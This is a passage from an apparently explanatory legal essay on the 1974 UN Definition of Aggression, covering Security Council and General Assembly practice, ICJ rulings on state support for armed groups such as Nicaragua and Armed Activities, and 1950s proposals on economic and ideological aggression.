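The fourth note addresses a gap in Article 5 that worried Egypt and Syria, which both had territory under Israeli occupation. The article bars recognition of gains from *aggression*, but some illegal force falls short of aggression, and a state might claim it could keep what it took that way. The two delegations wanted the article to cover gains from any threat or use of force. Instead, they got a note saying that the article does not weaken the existing rule against acquiring territory by threat or force.

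The other document is the United Nations' *Report of the Sixth Committee* (1974). The Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, discussed the draft that autumn and, instead of amending it, added two agreed statements to its report. Canada's delegate had warned in April that if some states proposed amendments, others would too, and the compromise could fail.

Landlocked states had asked for the blockade clause to cover a neighbour that cut off their access to the sea. They instead obtained a statement that nothing in the Definition justifies blocking that access contrary to international law, but the statement does not call such a blockage aggression.

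The second statement concerns the phrase "marine and air fleets" in Article 3(d), which could include fishing boats. Japan's delegate wanted to keep the phrase, arguing that an attack on his country's fleet would amount to a blockade of its coast. Ecuador's delegate wanted to delete it because his government claimed the right to detain and penalise foreign vessels acting unlawfully in its waters. The phrase stayed, and the statement says that the Definition does not affect a state's authority "within its national jurisdiction", provided the state exercises that authority consistently with the Charter. States at the time disagreed about how far out to sea that jurisdiction extended, so Japan and Ecuador could both accept the statement without resolving their disagreement about fishing boats.

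### Did states agree on words but not on meaning?

Julius Stone, a law professor in Sydney, thought this was true of the Definition as a whole. In *Hopes and Loopholes in the 1974 Definition of Aggression*, Stone (1977) addressed the Soviet claim that the text had deprived aggressors of "juridical loopholes and pretexts". He argued that governments had reached consensus on the words while keeping their own incompatible meanings.

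Ferencz defended the compromise. In his own proposal, written while the talks were still under way, he had kept whatever the delegates already agreed on, used the Charter's wording where they differed only over phrasing, and referred to earlier UN declarations on several disputed points. He admitted that the result had some ambiguity, and thought that any definition could only be a guide. In *The United Nations Consensus Definition Of Aggression*, he accepts that the final text reflects "the fears and doubts of our time" but sees it as part of a gradual movement towards a more secure world.

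Delegates' statements on the day the Special Committee adopted the text are a good test of Stone's charge. Two clauses of Article 2 matter most, because it sets out when the first state to use force is an aggressor.

The first is the clause that lets the Council clear that state. Delegates disagreed about what follows if the Council makes no finding, perhaps because a permanent member has vetoed one. Mexico's delegate said that the presumption of aggression then stands, since only a Council decision can overturn it. He noted that the article treats first use as evidence of aggression "although" the Council may conclude otherwise, and argued that "provided that" would have made the presumption depend on the Council from the start. Romania's delegate agreed. The American delegate said that one must instead presume that the Council did not find the evidence persuasive.

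On the American reading, a single veto protects an attacker from both the finding and the presumption. On the Mexican reading, a veto blocks the finding but leaves the presumption in place, and the attacker's allies would need a Council decision to remove it. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 had worked in a similar way. The wording slightly favours the Mexican reading, because the only decision it describes is one that clears the first user. But it also calls first use "evidence", which is not a verdict until the Council judges it.

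Delegates disagreed about whether the second clause, "other relevant circumstances", covered a state's purposes. An earlier version of the article had expressly mentioned the purposes of the states involved, but the negotiators deleted this. Britain's delegate said he had agreed to the deletion on the understanding that "other relevant circumstances" necessarily included purposes. The American, Canadian and Japanese delegates also thought that intent still counted. Mexico's delegate welcomed the deletion as showing that intent had no legal relevance, and Yugoslavia's delegate also denied that the phrase covered purposes. Cyprus's delegate said that bringing intent into Article 2 would "make a mockery of the whole definition". The difference would matter whenever a government used force first and claimed a protective purpose, such as rescuing its citizens.

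The Soviet delegate sided with the Western powers on this point, although his country had been promoting a definition based on first use since 1933. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union no longer faced the hostile judges Litvinov had feared. It now had a veto in the Security Council, which would judge whether an act was aggression, so it risked less by letting the Council consider factors other than who used force first.

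Stone was right about both clauses, and the delegates knew it. Japan's delegate said it would be unrealistic to think the articles allowed only one interpretation, and Canada's said the compromises had "inevitably opened the door to differing interpretations". These clauses would also matter most in a hard case, where the Council was divided or the attacker claimed a good motive.

But Stone's charge does not hold for the whole text. No delegate that day disputed that invasion and bombardment belong on the list. The six powers had left first use out of their draft but accepted it as evidence. The thirteen powers had left armed bands off their list but accepted a clause on them. The Soviet Union gave up a list that might have bound the Council. These concessions narrowed the argument over first use from whether it counts to how much it counts and who can set it aside.

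## Who decides that aggression has occurred?

The Security Council has almost complete freedom in deciding whether a state has committed an act of aggression. Ferencz reported in *Defining Aggression* that nobody on the committee that drafted the 1974 Definition disputed the Council's sole authority to make this finding. By 2024 the Council had never formally made one, although it has used the word "aggression" in more than two dozen resolutions, most directed at the white-minority governments of southern Africa.

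### Two ways to depart from the list

The Definition gives the Security Council discretion in two places. One is Article 2, which lets the Council decline to call a listed act aggression. *Aggression* (Dinstein, 2012) describes two situations in which the Council would be right to clear the state that fired first. In one, foreign troops stay after the host state withdraws its consent, and the host opens fire to make them leave. In the other, a few stray bullets cross a border and hurt nobody.

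Article 4 lets the Council treat acts outside the list as aggression. In November 1977 it condemned "acts of aggression" by mercenaries against Benin without suggesting that any state was involved, although the Definition covers only bands that a state has sent or helped. Dinstein cites the case to argue that armed groups can commit aggression on their own. But Pezzano (2024), in *La agresión y los deberes del Consejo de Seguridad*, thinks similar resolutions show that the Council was using the word loosely, because aggression in law is something one state does to another.

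The Council would have had this freedom anyway, since an Assembly resolution cannot reduce the Council's powers under the Charter. But because the Assembly wrote this discretion into the Definition, it cannot argue that the Council misapplies the Definition by ignoring the list.

### Why a permanent member cannot be named against its will

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The Charter's voting rules protect each of them from a finding of aggression, in the following way:

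1. A finding of aggression is a decision of substance, so it needs nine votes out of fifteen.
2. A single vote against it by a permanent member defeats it, however many others are in favour. An abstention does not.
3. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter. Findings of aggression come under Chapter VII, where no such duty exists, so the accused state may vote on its own case.
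4. Removing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

The Council went through the first three steps on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A large group of states proposed a resolution deploring Russia's "aggression". Eleven members voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so its ambassador chaired the meeting.

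Permanent members can also use the veto to protect other states. In December 1981 Israel extended its law and administration to the Golan Heights, Syrian territory it had occupied since 1967. The Council declared the decision void. In January 1982 Jordan proposed a draft resolution that went further. It quoted the Definition's clause on annexation and would have found an act of aggression under Article 39. According to Pezzano, the draft received exactly the nine votes it needed, with five abstentions, and failed because the United States voted against it. The American delegate said she did not believe that Israel had annexed the territory. In 1981 Britain, France and the United States had together vetoed a draft that would have declared South Africa's occupation of Namibia an act of aggression.

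### When has the Council used the word?

Pezzano lists 26 resolutions in which the Council condemned "aggression" or "aggressive acts", and Dinstein mentions one more. The 27 resolutions fall into a few groups:

| Conduct condemned | Resolutions | Years |
|---|---|---|
| South African attacks on Angola | 10 | 1976–1987 |
| Southern Rhodesia's actions against its neighbours | 6 | 1973–1979 |
| South African attacks on Botswana and Lesotho | 4 | 1982–1985 |
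| Mercenary attacks on Benin and the Seychelles | 4 | 1977–1982 |
| Attacks in Tunisia | 2 | 1985, 1988 |
| Iraqi raids on diplomatic premises in Kuwait | 1 | 1990 |

Twenty of them concern South Africa or Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white-minority government had declared independence illegally. In March 1978, the Council condemned a Rhodesian raid into Zambia as hostile and unprovoked aggression. *Security Council again condemns South Africa for 'unprovoked aggression' against Angola* records that in October 1985 the Council unanimously condemned South Africa's "premeditated and unprovoked aggression" against Angola. A few days earlier, it had condemned Israel's air raid on the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis as an "act of armed aggression", in a resolution that passed because the United States abstained.

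Most lawyers do not count any of these as a formal finding under Article 39. Pezzano gives several reasons. In some cases the Council had already classified the situation as a threat to the peace or a breach of it, and kept that classification. It adopted nearly all the resolutions without invoking its enforcement powers under Chapter VII. Where it said that the attacker owed compensation, it treated the attack like any other unlawful act. In 1987 it called South Africa's "acts of aggression" against Angola "a serious threat to international peace and security", which suggests that it was using "aggression" as a description and "threat" as the legal category.

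The resolution on Kuwait is the most disputed. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and the Council called the invasion a "breach of the peace". In September, after Iraqi forces entered diplomatic premises and abducted foreigners from them, the Council condemned those "aggressive acts" in a resolution that did invoke Chapter VII. The scholar Carrie McDougall thinks this may qualify as a formal finding of aggression. Pezzano disagrees, because the Charter does not use the phrase "aggressive acts" and raids on embassies are not on the 1974 list. Cuba's delegate complained at the time that the Council was using stronger language about the embassies than it had about the invasion of the whole country.

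### The wars without a finding

The Council also used "breach of the peace" for North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and, in 1987, the war between Iran and Iraq. When Rwanda and Uganda invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998, the Council eventually found a "threat to the peace". Pezzano also lists wars in which nobody sought a finding of aggression, including the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. In three of these wars, a permanent member was among the invaders. Governments seldom propose a finding that they know will fail, so a count of vetoes understates the veto's effect.

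The Definition seems to have made little difference to the Council's decisions. Wilmshurst concludes in a note for the UN General Assembly that the Council has "rarely if ever" used it as the guide it was meant to be. Dinstein says the Council has ignored it altogether. He attributes this partly to the Council's dislike of being told which criteria to apply, but mainly to how it reaches decisions. Its members have to assemble nine votes and avoid a veto, and a legal definition helps with neither. The Council also doesn't need to find aggression in order to act. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed sanctions, recognised Kuwait's right of self-defence, authorised a war and held Iraq liable for the damage, all without making that finding.

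### The General Assembly as a substitute

The Council could act on Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. He returned in August, and in November the General Assembly, where the United States then had a reliable majority, adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace. Under the resolution, if the Council fails to act on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression because its permanent members disagree, the Assembly takes up the matter at once. It can recommend collective measures, including armed force where there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council can itself call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no state can veto that call because it is procedural.

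In February 1951 the Assembly found that the People's Republic of China had "engaged in aggression in Korea". In February 1982, after the United States vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on the Golan Heights, the Assembly declared Israel's decision on the territory an act of aggression under Article 39 and the 1974 Definition. It was less direct in 1980, when it "deplored" the armed intervention in Afghanistan, as United Nations University's *General Assembly Action on Peace and Security over Time* notes. That resolution did not name the Soviet Union.

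Lawyers disagree about whether the General Assembly may determine that aggression has occurred. Dinstein considers this an encroachment on the Security Council's powers that does not conform to the Charter. The International Court of Justice, however, advised in 1962 that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary" and not exclusive. The Court's view fits better with the Charter, which allows the Assembly to discuss questions of peace and make recommendations on them. But the Assembly can only recommend measures, so each government would still decide how to respond, even if no one disputed the finding.

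The Assembly's response to the invasion of Ukraine shows that the procedure can be used to condemn aggression but does not force the aggressor to stop. Two days after Russia's veto, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, its first such call in forty years. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly adopted Resolution ES-11/1, entitled "Aggression against Ukraine", by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against. The resolution quotes the 1974 Definition and "deplores in the strongest terms the aggression by the Russian Federation against Ukraine". It also demands that Russia withdraw its forces immediately, which Russia did not do.

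By 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion, the United States had changed its position. That day the Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Ukraine and its European supporters, that again referred to "the aggression against Ukraine". The vote was 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States and Russia both voted against. The United States had proposed its own short resolution, which mourned the loss of life in the "Russian Federation-Ukraine conflict" and called for a swift end to it but did not identify who had started it. The Assembly amended the text to mention Russia's "full-scale invasion" and passed it by 93 votes to 8, with the United States among the 73 abstentions.

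Later that day the Security Council adopted the American text without those amendments, as Resolution 2774. Ten members voted in favour, including Russia, China and the United States. The five European members other than Russia abstained, although Britain and France could have vetoed it. Within a few hours, one UN body had described the war as an invasion by Russia and another as a conflict between two countries. The number of governments willing to vote for the word "aggression" had fallen by about a third, although the facts of February 2022 had not changed.

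### A debate after every veto

In April 2022 the Assembly also decided to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Permanent members keep the veto but are now expected to defend its use in public.

On 17 September 2026, for example, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), other recent vetoes blocked resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza and for an end to the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026.

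On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the draft described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. It would also have ended a peacekeeping mission that was supposed to help prepare a referendum on the territory's future. The Assembly began its debate on 10 November. *La Asamblea General de la ONU deja al descubierto las diferencias* (García, 2026) reports that the Assembly took no new decision that day on the territory's status. Neither this veto nor the earlier one concerned a finding of aggression. This one stopped a majority from endorsing a claim to annexed territory, so vetoes do not always favour the side that took land.

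### The Court's reluctance

No state can veto a ruling by the International Court of Justice, but the Court can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. It used the Definition in *Nicaragua*, where it held that the clause on armed bands reflects customary law. Dinstein finds it paradoxical that lawyers now cite the Definition mostly in arguments about self-defence, although the Assembly wrote it to guide the Council.

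The Court has been much less willing to call a state an aggressor. In 2005 it ruled on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, after the Congo had asked it to find a breach of the ban on aggression. The judges held that the intervention was "of such a magnitude and duration" that it was a "grave violation of the prohibition on the use of force", but they did not call it aggression. Judge Simma, who agreed with the result, objected to the omission. He thought that the invasion deserved the name if any military activity before the Court ever had, and that the Council's political reasons for avoiding the word should not bind a court.

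Criminal courts decide separately whether aggression has occurred when they try individual leaders, and the International Criminal Court can in some cases proceed without a finding by the UN Security Council.

### Should the Council be free to say nothing?

Arguments for leaving the decision to the Council's discretion predate the Definition. At San Francisco in 1945, Paul-Boncour's committee worried that a fixed list of acts of aggression would make the Council's response automatic and "bring about a premature application of enforcement measures". *Defining International Aggression* reports that in the debates of the early 1950s, Greece proposed leaving aggression undefined and letting the Council alone decide when it had occurred. Britain and the United States supported the proposal.

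The argument is that the Council's first job is to stop the fighting, and judging who was at fault may have to wait. A government that the UN has called an aggressor may refuse to negotiate, or decide it has nothing left to lose. In February 2025 the United States made a similar case for its neutral wording, saying that earlier Assembly resolutions condemning Russia had failed to stop the war.

But neutral wording can be unfair to the victim. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, the Security Council demanded that all parties cease fire. The legal scholar Alexander Orakhelashvili objects that the Council was telling a state acting in self-defence to stop. Pezzano accepts that the Council may do this, but only if it takes effective measures to replace the victim's defence.

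Pezzano also argues that the Council must make some finding. Under Article 39 it "shall determine" the existence of any act of aggression, whereas under Articles 41 and 42 it "may" adopt particular measures. He argues that the San Francisco committee left the matter open because no definition of aggression existed, and one has existed since 1974. He cites an appeals ruling by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that described aggression as "more amenable to a legal determination" than a threat to the peace. In his view, the Council meets its duty if it finds a breach of the peace and acts on it, as it did over Kuwait, but not if it does nothing.

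His reading of the text is plausible but, as he acknowledges, hard to reconcile with decades of practice. He points out that no government openly denied the duty in the debates he examined. That is fairly weak evidence, because a government that wants to avoid a finding can dispute the facts instead. Also, no court can order the Council to vote.

The other objection to the Council's discretion dates from the drafting debates of 1969, when some delegates said that a definition the Council could disregard was worthless. The Council's record supports them. It used the word "aggression" ten times in resolutions about Angola, where talks were possible, which suggests that protecting negotiations was not its main reason for withholding the word elsewhere. In December 1988, a year after the last of those resolutions, South Africa signed a peace agreement with Angola and Cuba. The resolutions may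 not have helped, but they evidently did not prevent a settlement.

The Council's discretion over whether to use the word "aggression" is also easier to defend than the veto. If most members choose neutral language because they think it will save lives, they are exercising judgement and can be right. In February 2022, by contrast, eleven members judged the word appropriate, but Russia, the accused state, vetoed the draft resolution.

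## When does support for armed groups abroad count as aggression?

An invading army leaves little doubt about which state sent it. A government that fights through rebels or mercenaries can deny involvement, and lawyers then have to answer three separate questions:

- Do the group's acts count in law as acts of the state? Lawyers call this attribution.
- Was the state's own help unlawful, whoever did the fighting?
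- May the victim use force against the state that helped?

A state can break international law by arming rebels abroad without becoming responsible for everything they do or giving the victim state a right to use force against it. The main rulings come from the International Court of Justice, which has interpreted Article 3(g) of the 1974 Definition narrowly.

### From "supporting" to "sending"

The drafters agreed on Article 3(g) only after removing the Western draft's references to organising and supporting armed bands. According to the United Nations report, several governments in the 1971 debate thought the list of acts of aggression might include sending armed bands but not supporting subversion, which they considered too vague. Others answered that the Charter bans illegal force whatever the method, so a state should not escape the ban by "a judicious selection of means to an illegal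 end". They relied on the requirement of proportionality to limit the victim's response.

The final text covers "sending" armed bands, or a state's "substantial involvement therein", if their violence is as grave as the other acts on the list. The word "therein" is ambiguous. If it refers to the sending, the state must have helped send the fighters, for example by assembling them at the border and transporting them across. If it refers to the acts of armed force, planning the attacks or supplying intelligence for them could be enough.

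The delegates' statements when the definition was adopted, recorded in the United Nations report of 1974, do not settle how much involvement counts as "substantial". France's delegate said that organising or preparing armed bands was not aggression until someone sent them. Canada's delegate considered the distinction between direct and indirect aggression artificial, and said all that mattered was whether there was enough armed force and whether it was attributable to a state. Indonesia's delegate thought the word "substantial" unnecessary.

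Mexico's delegate was more worried about how governments would use the clause. He said it must not give states new grounds to claim self-defence, because a definition meant to discourage force would then legitimise it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice nevertheless used the clause, Article 3(g), to explain what an armed attack is. As Wilmshurst points out in her note for the UN General Assembly, the clause has since had a firmer legal standing than the Definition as a whole, whose customary status remains controversial.

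### What the United States did in Nicaragua

In July 1979 the left-wing Sandinistas overthrew Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza. Some of his National Guardsmen fled to Honduras and raided the border from there. A Nicaraguan commander later described them to the International Court of Justice as a few small, poorly armed bands that mainly rustled cattle and killed some civilians.

In 1981 the United States began financing these opponents of the Sandinistas, who became known as the contras. According to press reports cited by the Court, their numbers grew from about 500 in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. The Court found that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" one of their two main organisations, the Nicaraguan Democratic Force. The United States also supplied aircraft, radar coverage and information on government troop movements. Edgar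 Chamorro, a former leader of the organisation, said in an affidavit that CIA officers gave it orders, telling it in 1983 to spare farms and crops and in 1984 to do the opposite. Congress ended the military funding in September 1984 and later approved $27 million for food, clothing, medicine and similar aid.

The CIA also carried out its own attacks, using Latin American operatives it paid. On 10 October 1983 the operatives attacked the port of Corinto by air and sea, destroying five oil storage tanks and forcing many residents to leave. Early in 1984 the agency had mines laid in Nicaraguan ports. Chamorro said the CIA told his organisation to claim responsibility for some of the attacks.

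The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving weapons from Nicaragua. The United States did not take part in the final phase of the case, so the judges had to assess this argument without hearing it presented.

### What the Court decided

The Court treated the CIA's own attacks as acts of the United States because American agents had helped plan, direct and support them. It did not treat the contras' acts the same way. Nicaragua accused the contras of murder, torture, rape and kidnapping, and wanted the United States held responsible. The Court said Nicaragua would have to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which these crimes took place. Even a decisive part in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations was not enough, because the contras could have committed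 such crimes without American control.

Nicaragua could also have succeeded by showing that the contras depended on the United States so completely that they were in effect one of its organs. The Court accepted that they had been dependent in the early years, but it lacked evidence that the United States had used the resulting control. The contras also kept fighting after the military aid stopped.

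The United States was still responsible for its own conduct. The Court held that arming and training the contras was an unlawful use of force. Funding them was not in itself a use of force, but it was unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. The judges did not explain why they treated money differently from weapons and training. One possible reason is that money can also pay for food or salaries, so its link to any particular violence is weaker.

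The International Court of Justice has distinguished a state's own acts from those of an armed group it supports. According to the summary of its judgment in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court found by fourteen votes to one that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving the contras a CIA manual on guerrilla warfare. In the same finding, the court saw no basis for treating any breaches the contras had committed as American acts.

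The Court rejected the defence based on El Salvador by twelve votes to three. It accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels between July 1979 and early 1981, but it was not satisfied that the Nicaraguan government was responsible. It added that the defence would have failed even if the government had been responsible, because providing rebels with "weapons or logistical or other support" may be a use of force or an intervention but is not an armed attack.

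The timing also weakened the American case. El Salvador's government completely repulsed the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, several months before the United States began to act against Nicaragua. El Salvador did not publicly declare that it had suffered an armed attack until August 1984, after Nicaragua brought the case.

### The dissents

Schwebel, the American judge on the Court, disagreed with the majority about both the facts and the law (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, 1986). He considered Nicaragua the principal channel for weapons to the Salvadoran rebels from 1979 onwards. He also found that rebel commanders had directed the insurgency from Nicaraguan territory, that Nicaragua and Cuba had trained the fighters, and that Nicaragua's representatives had made false statements to the Court about these activities. He concluded that this support was "tantamount to an armed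 attack" and that the majority had contradicted the 1974 Definition. In his view, Nicaragua was the aggressor because it had used force first, and the United States could lawfully defend El Salvador, even on Nicaraguan soil.

The British judge, Robert Jennings, took a middle position. He agreed that supplying weapons is not an armed attack by itself but thought it could be part of one when combined with other involvement. He wrote that it was "going much too far" to rule out weapons combined with logistical support as an armed attack.

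Jennings's reading of the text is more convincing. Logistics can decide whether a raid happens at all, and the majority's sentence leaves very little for "substantial involvement" to cover. But if Nicaragua's help to the Salvadoran rebels was an armed attack, as Schwebel held, then his own country's help to the contras was surely one too, and Nicaragua could have claimed a right to strike the United States. Both superpowers were arming rebels in several countries at the time, and the majority's rule at least meant that this alone gave none of the governments concerned a legal ground for open war.

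### A looser test at the Yugoslavia tribunal

In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected effective control as the test for organised armed groups. It was hearing the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes committed against Muslims and Croats in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international armed conflict. The Yugoslav army had officially withdrawn from Bosnia in May 1992, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army it left behind was still fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf.

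The judges held that a state is responsible for an organised military group if it has overall control of it. As well as financing, training and equipping the group, the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan its general military activity, but it need not have ordered any particular operation. The judges kept a stricter test for private individuals and loose bands, under which the state must have specifically instructed the act or approved it afterwards. They reasoned that an organised group has a chain of command, so a state that helps to run the group as a whole can expect its members to comply. They also thought that states should not be able to escape responsibility by using such groups in place of their own soldiers.

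In 2007, the International Court of Justice kept to the effective control test in its judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had paid and supplied those forces for years, and it might well have been responsible for the killings under the overall control test. The Court said that overall control might suit the question the tribunal had to answer, whether a conflict was international, but that as a test of state responsibility it stretched the link between a state and its conduct "almost to breaking point". Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the massacre, so the Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia.

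The Court still held that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent the genocide, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did not use it. A strict test of attribution is easier to defend when a separate duty covers the sponsor's own failures, as one did here under the Genocide Convention. But a government's control over a proxy is hard to prove under such a test, because the government has every reason to give its orders secretly and the victim must connect it to each operation.

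### Uganda's two roles in the Congo

In *Armed Activities*, its 2005 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Court applied the rules to Uganda both as a victim of rebels and as a sponsor of them.

Uganda claimed self-defence, saying that rebels based in eastern Congo had repeatedly attacked it. The Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the attacks. The rebels had not been sent by the Congo or on its behalf within the meaning of Article 3(g), so Uganda had no right of self-defence against the Congo, even if the attacks were counted together. The Court added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate to cross-border raids.

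Uganda also complained that the Congo had tolerated the rebels. The Court rejected this claim for the earlier years because the border region was mountainous and remote, and the central government had no real presence there. The 1933 definition had similarly allowed for weak governments by excusing a state that took all the measures in its power.

Uganda trained and armed a Congolese rebel movement led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. The Court did not attribute the movement's conduct to Uganda, because it found no proof that Uganda had created the movement or controlled how Bemba used the help. But it held that the military support itself breached the bans on force and intervention, as American support for the contras had.

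### One raid under four tests

Suppose a state pays and arms a rebel group that formed in camps on its territory, and its officers help plan the group's campaign against a neighbour. The group crosses the border, captures a garrison town and kills sixty soldiers. The state did not order this raid and may not have known about it.

| Test | What it decides | Result | May the neighbour strike the sponsor? |
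|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth act of the 1933 definition | Who is the aggressor | The sponsor, because it supported a band that invaded from its territory | Yes, without becoming the aggressor |
| Article 3(g) | Whether the sponsor committed an act of aggression | Disputed, because planning the campaign may or may not be "substantial involvement" | Only if it is, and the raid is grave enough to be an armed attack |
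| Effective control | Whether the raid is the sponsor's act | No, because it did not direct this operation | Not on the ground that the raid was the sponsor's act |
| Overall control | Whether the raid is the sponsor's act | Yes, because it helped to plan the campaign as well as paying for it | Yes, if the raid is grave enough to be an armed attack |

Under current law, arming the group is an unlawful use of force whichever row applies, and any force used in reply must be necessary and proportionate. If the sponsor had ordered the raid, it would be the aggressor under all four tests. If it had only sent money, it might still have been the aggressor under the 1933 definition, but not under the other three tests.

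The tests therefore differ most in how they treat sponsors that direct a war in general and leave the details to others, as a careful government would. The effective control test is also hard to reconcile with the phrase "substantial involvement" in Article 3(g). A state can be substantially involved in a raid without controlling it, so if the phrase is to have any meaning of its own, it should cover some raids that are not attributable to the state.

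### When the host state is "unwilling or unable"

Sometimes an armed group attacks from a country whose government does not support it. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, the victim state may then use force against the group there without the host government's consent, if that government will not or cannot stop the attacks. This right does not depend on treating the group's acts as those of the host state.

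When the United States began bombing Islamic State in Syria in September 2014, it told the Security Council that Iraq had asked for help against attacks from Syrian territory, and that Syria's government could not and would not deal with the group effectively. Turkey, Canada and Australia made similar claims the following year. Supporters of this position point out that Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack but does not specify that a state must have carried it out. They also cite the Security Council's resolutions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which recognised the right of self-defence although al-Qaeda was not a state. Without a right to use force against such groups abroad, they argue, a country would have to put up with attacks whenever a neighbouring government was too weak to prevent them.

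Critics reply that bombing a group also means bombing the country it is in, and that country may have done nothing wrong. The attacking government usually decides for itself whether its neighbour is unable to act. Mexico has warned at the UN that the doctrine amounts to widening Article 51 without amending the Charter. Olivier Corten, a legal scholar, argued in 2016 that too few states had endorsed it to make it customary law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a right that arises when one state makes an armed attack on another. In *Armed Activities*, it declined to say whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also justify self-defence. Two of its judges, Bruno Simma and Pieter Kooijmans, thought such attacks could, even when no state was behind them.

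The doctrine's supporters are responding to a real problem, but the doctrine makes the host country bear the harm, and the poorest governments are the most likely to qualify as "unable". Requiring states to ask for the host's cooperation first and to limit any strikes to the group itself would answer some of the objections, but not the objection that the attacking state judges its own case.

### Rwanda and the M23

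In January 2025 the M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo, captured Goma, the capital of North Kivu province, and in February it took Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu. UN experts had reported in 2024 that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan troops were fighting alongside the M23, and that Rwanda's army in practice controlled and directed the group's operations. Rwanda denied supporting the M23 and said it was taking defensive measures against the FDLR, a militia in eastern Congo founded by people who took part in the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi.

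If the experts were right about the Rwandan troops, much of the case needs no rule about proxies, because Article 3(a), the clause on invasion, covers soldiers who attack a neighbour's territory. The proxy tests matter for what the M23 did when Rwandan soldiers were not there. The experts' account easily fits the overall control test, since they said that Rwanda directed the group's operations as well as supplying it. Under the effective control test, the Congo would need evidence that Rwanda controlled each operation. It might find that evidence for the battle of Goma, but less easily for a killing or an illegal tax months later in a town that the M23 was governing.

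Rwanda's own argument depends on what the FDLR did and who was behind it. The UN experts also reported that Congolese forces had cooperated with the militia. Under *Nicaragua*, if the Congo gave the militia weapons, that would be unlawful but would not be an armed attack on Rwanda. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would help Rwanda more, because Rwanda would not have to show that the Congo was behind the militia. It would still have to show that the FDLR had carried out an armed attack. It would also have to show that helping rebels capture two provincial capitals was a necessary and proportionate reply, which would be very hard.

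On 21 February 2025 the Security Council unanimously called on Rwanda's army to stop supporting the M23 and to leave Congolese territory without preconditions, but it did not call Rwanda's conduct aggression. In June the two governments signed an agreement in Washington that linked an end to Rwanda's "defensive measures" to Congolese action against the FDLR. Their presidents reaffirmed it on 4 December, and within days the M23 entered Uvira, another city in South Kivu.

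## Why were propaganda, subversion and economic pressure left out?

The 1974 Definition covers only armed force, so a state can ruin a neighbour's economy or urge the neighbour's people to revolt without committing an act of aggression. In the 1950s many governments wanted a wider definition. The Soviet Union and several Latin American states proposed to include economic pressure, and others, including Western delegates, wanted to include subversion. Opponents argued that nobody could separate such conduct from ordinary policy, and that a state might claim a right of armed self-defence against anything the UN called aggression.

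### The proposals of the 1950s

In October 1954 the Soviet Union submitted a draft that began with armed attack and then added three other kinds of aggression. The United Nations' *Question of defining aggression* (1954) gives the text:

- Indirect aggression, which here meant subversion: encouraging "subversive activity against another State", fomenting civil war there, or promoting "an internal upheaval" or "a change of policy in favour of the aggressor"
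- Economic aggression: being the first to take "measures of economic pressure" that threaten the bases of another state's economic life, to stop it from "exploiting or nationalizing its own natural riches", or to blockade it economically
- Ideological aggression: encouraging propaganda for war or for the use of weapons of mass destruction, or promoting "fascist-nazi views", racial and national exclusiveness, and hatred of other peoples

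The clause on natural riches reflected a recent case, Britain's boycott of Iranian oil after Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951. Other clauses were very broad. The one on promoting a change of policy in one's own country's favour, for example, would cover an embassy that persuades its host government to lower a tariff.

Bolivia had argued two years earlier that economic pressure could be aggression. Its draft of January 1952, quoted in the United Nations' *Question of defining aggression* (1952), counted as aggression any "unilateral action to deprive a State of the economic resources" it earned from fair trade, or "to endanger its basic economy", if this put the State's security at risk. Bolivia depended mainly on tin and was in a dispute with the United States over the price. Its delegate, Iturralde, said that states were equal in law but not in wealth, so the strong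 could press the weak into unfair treaties. He considered such treaties to be aggression.

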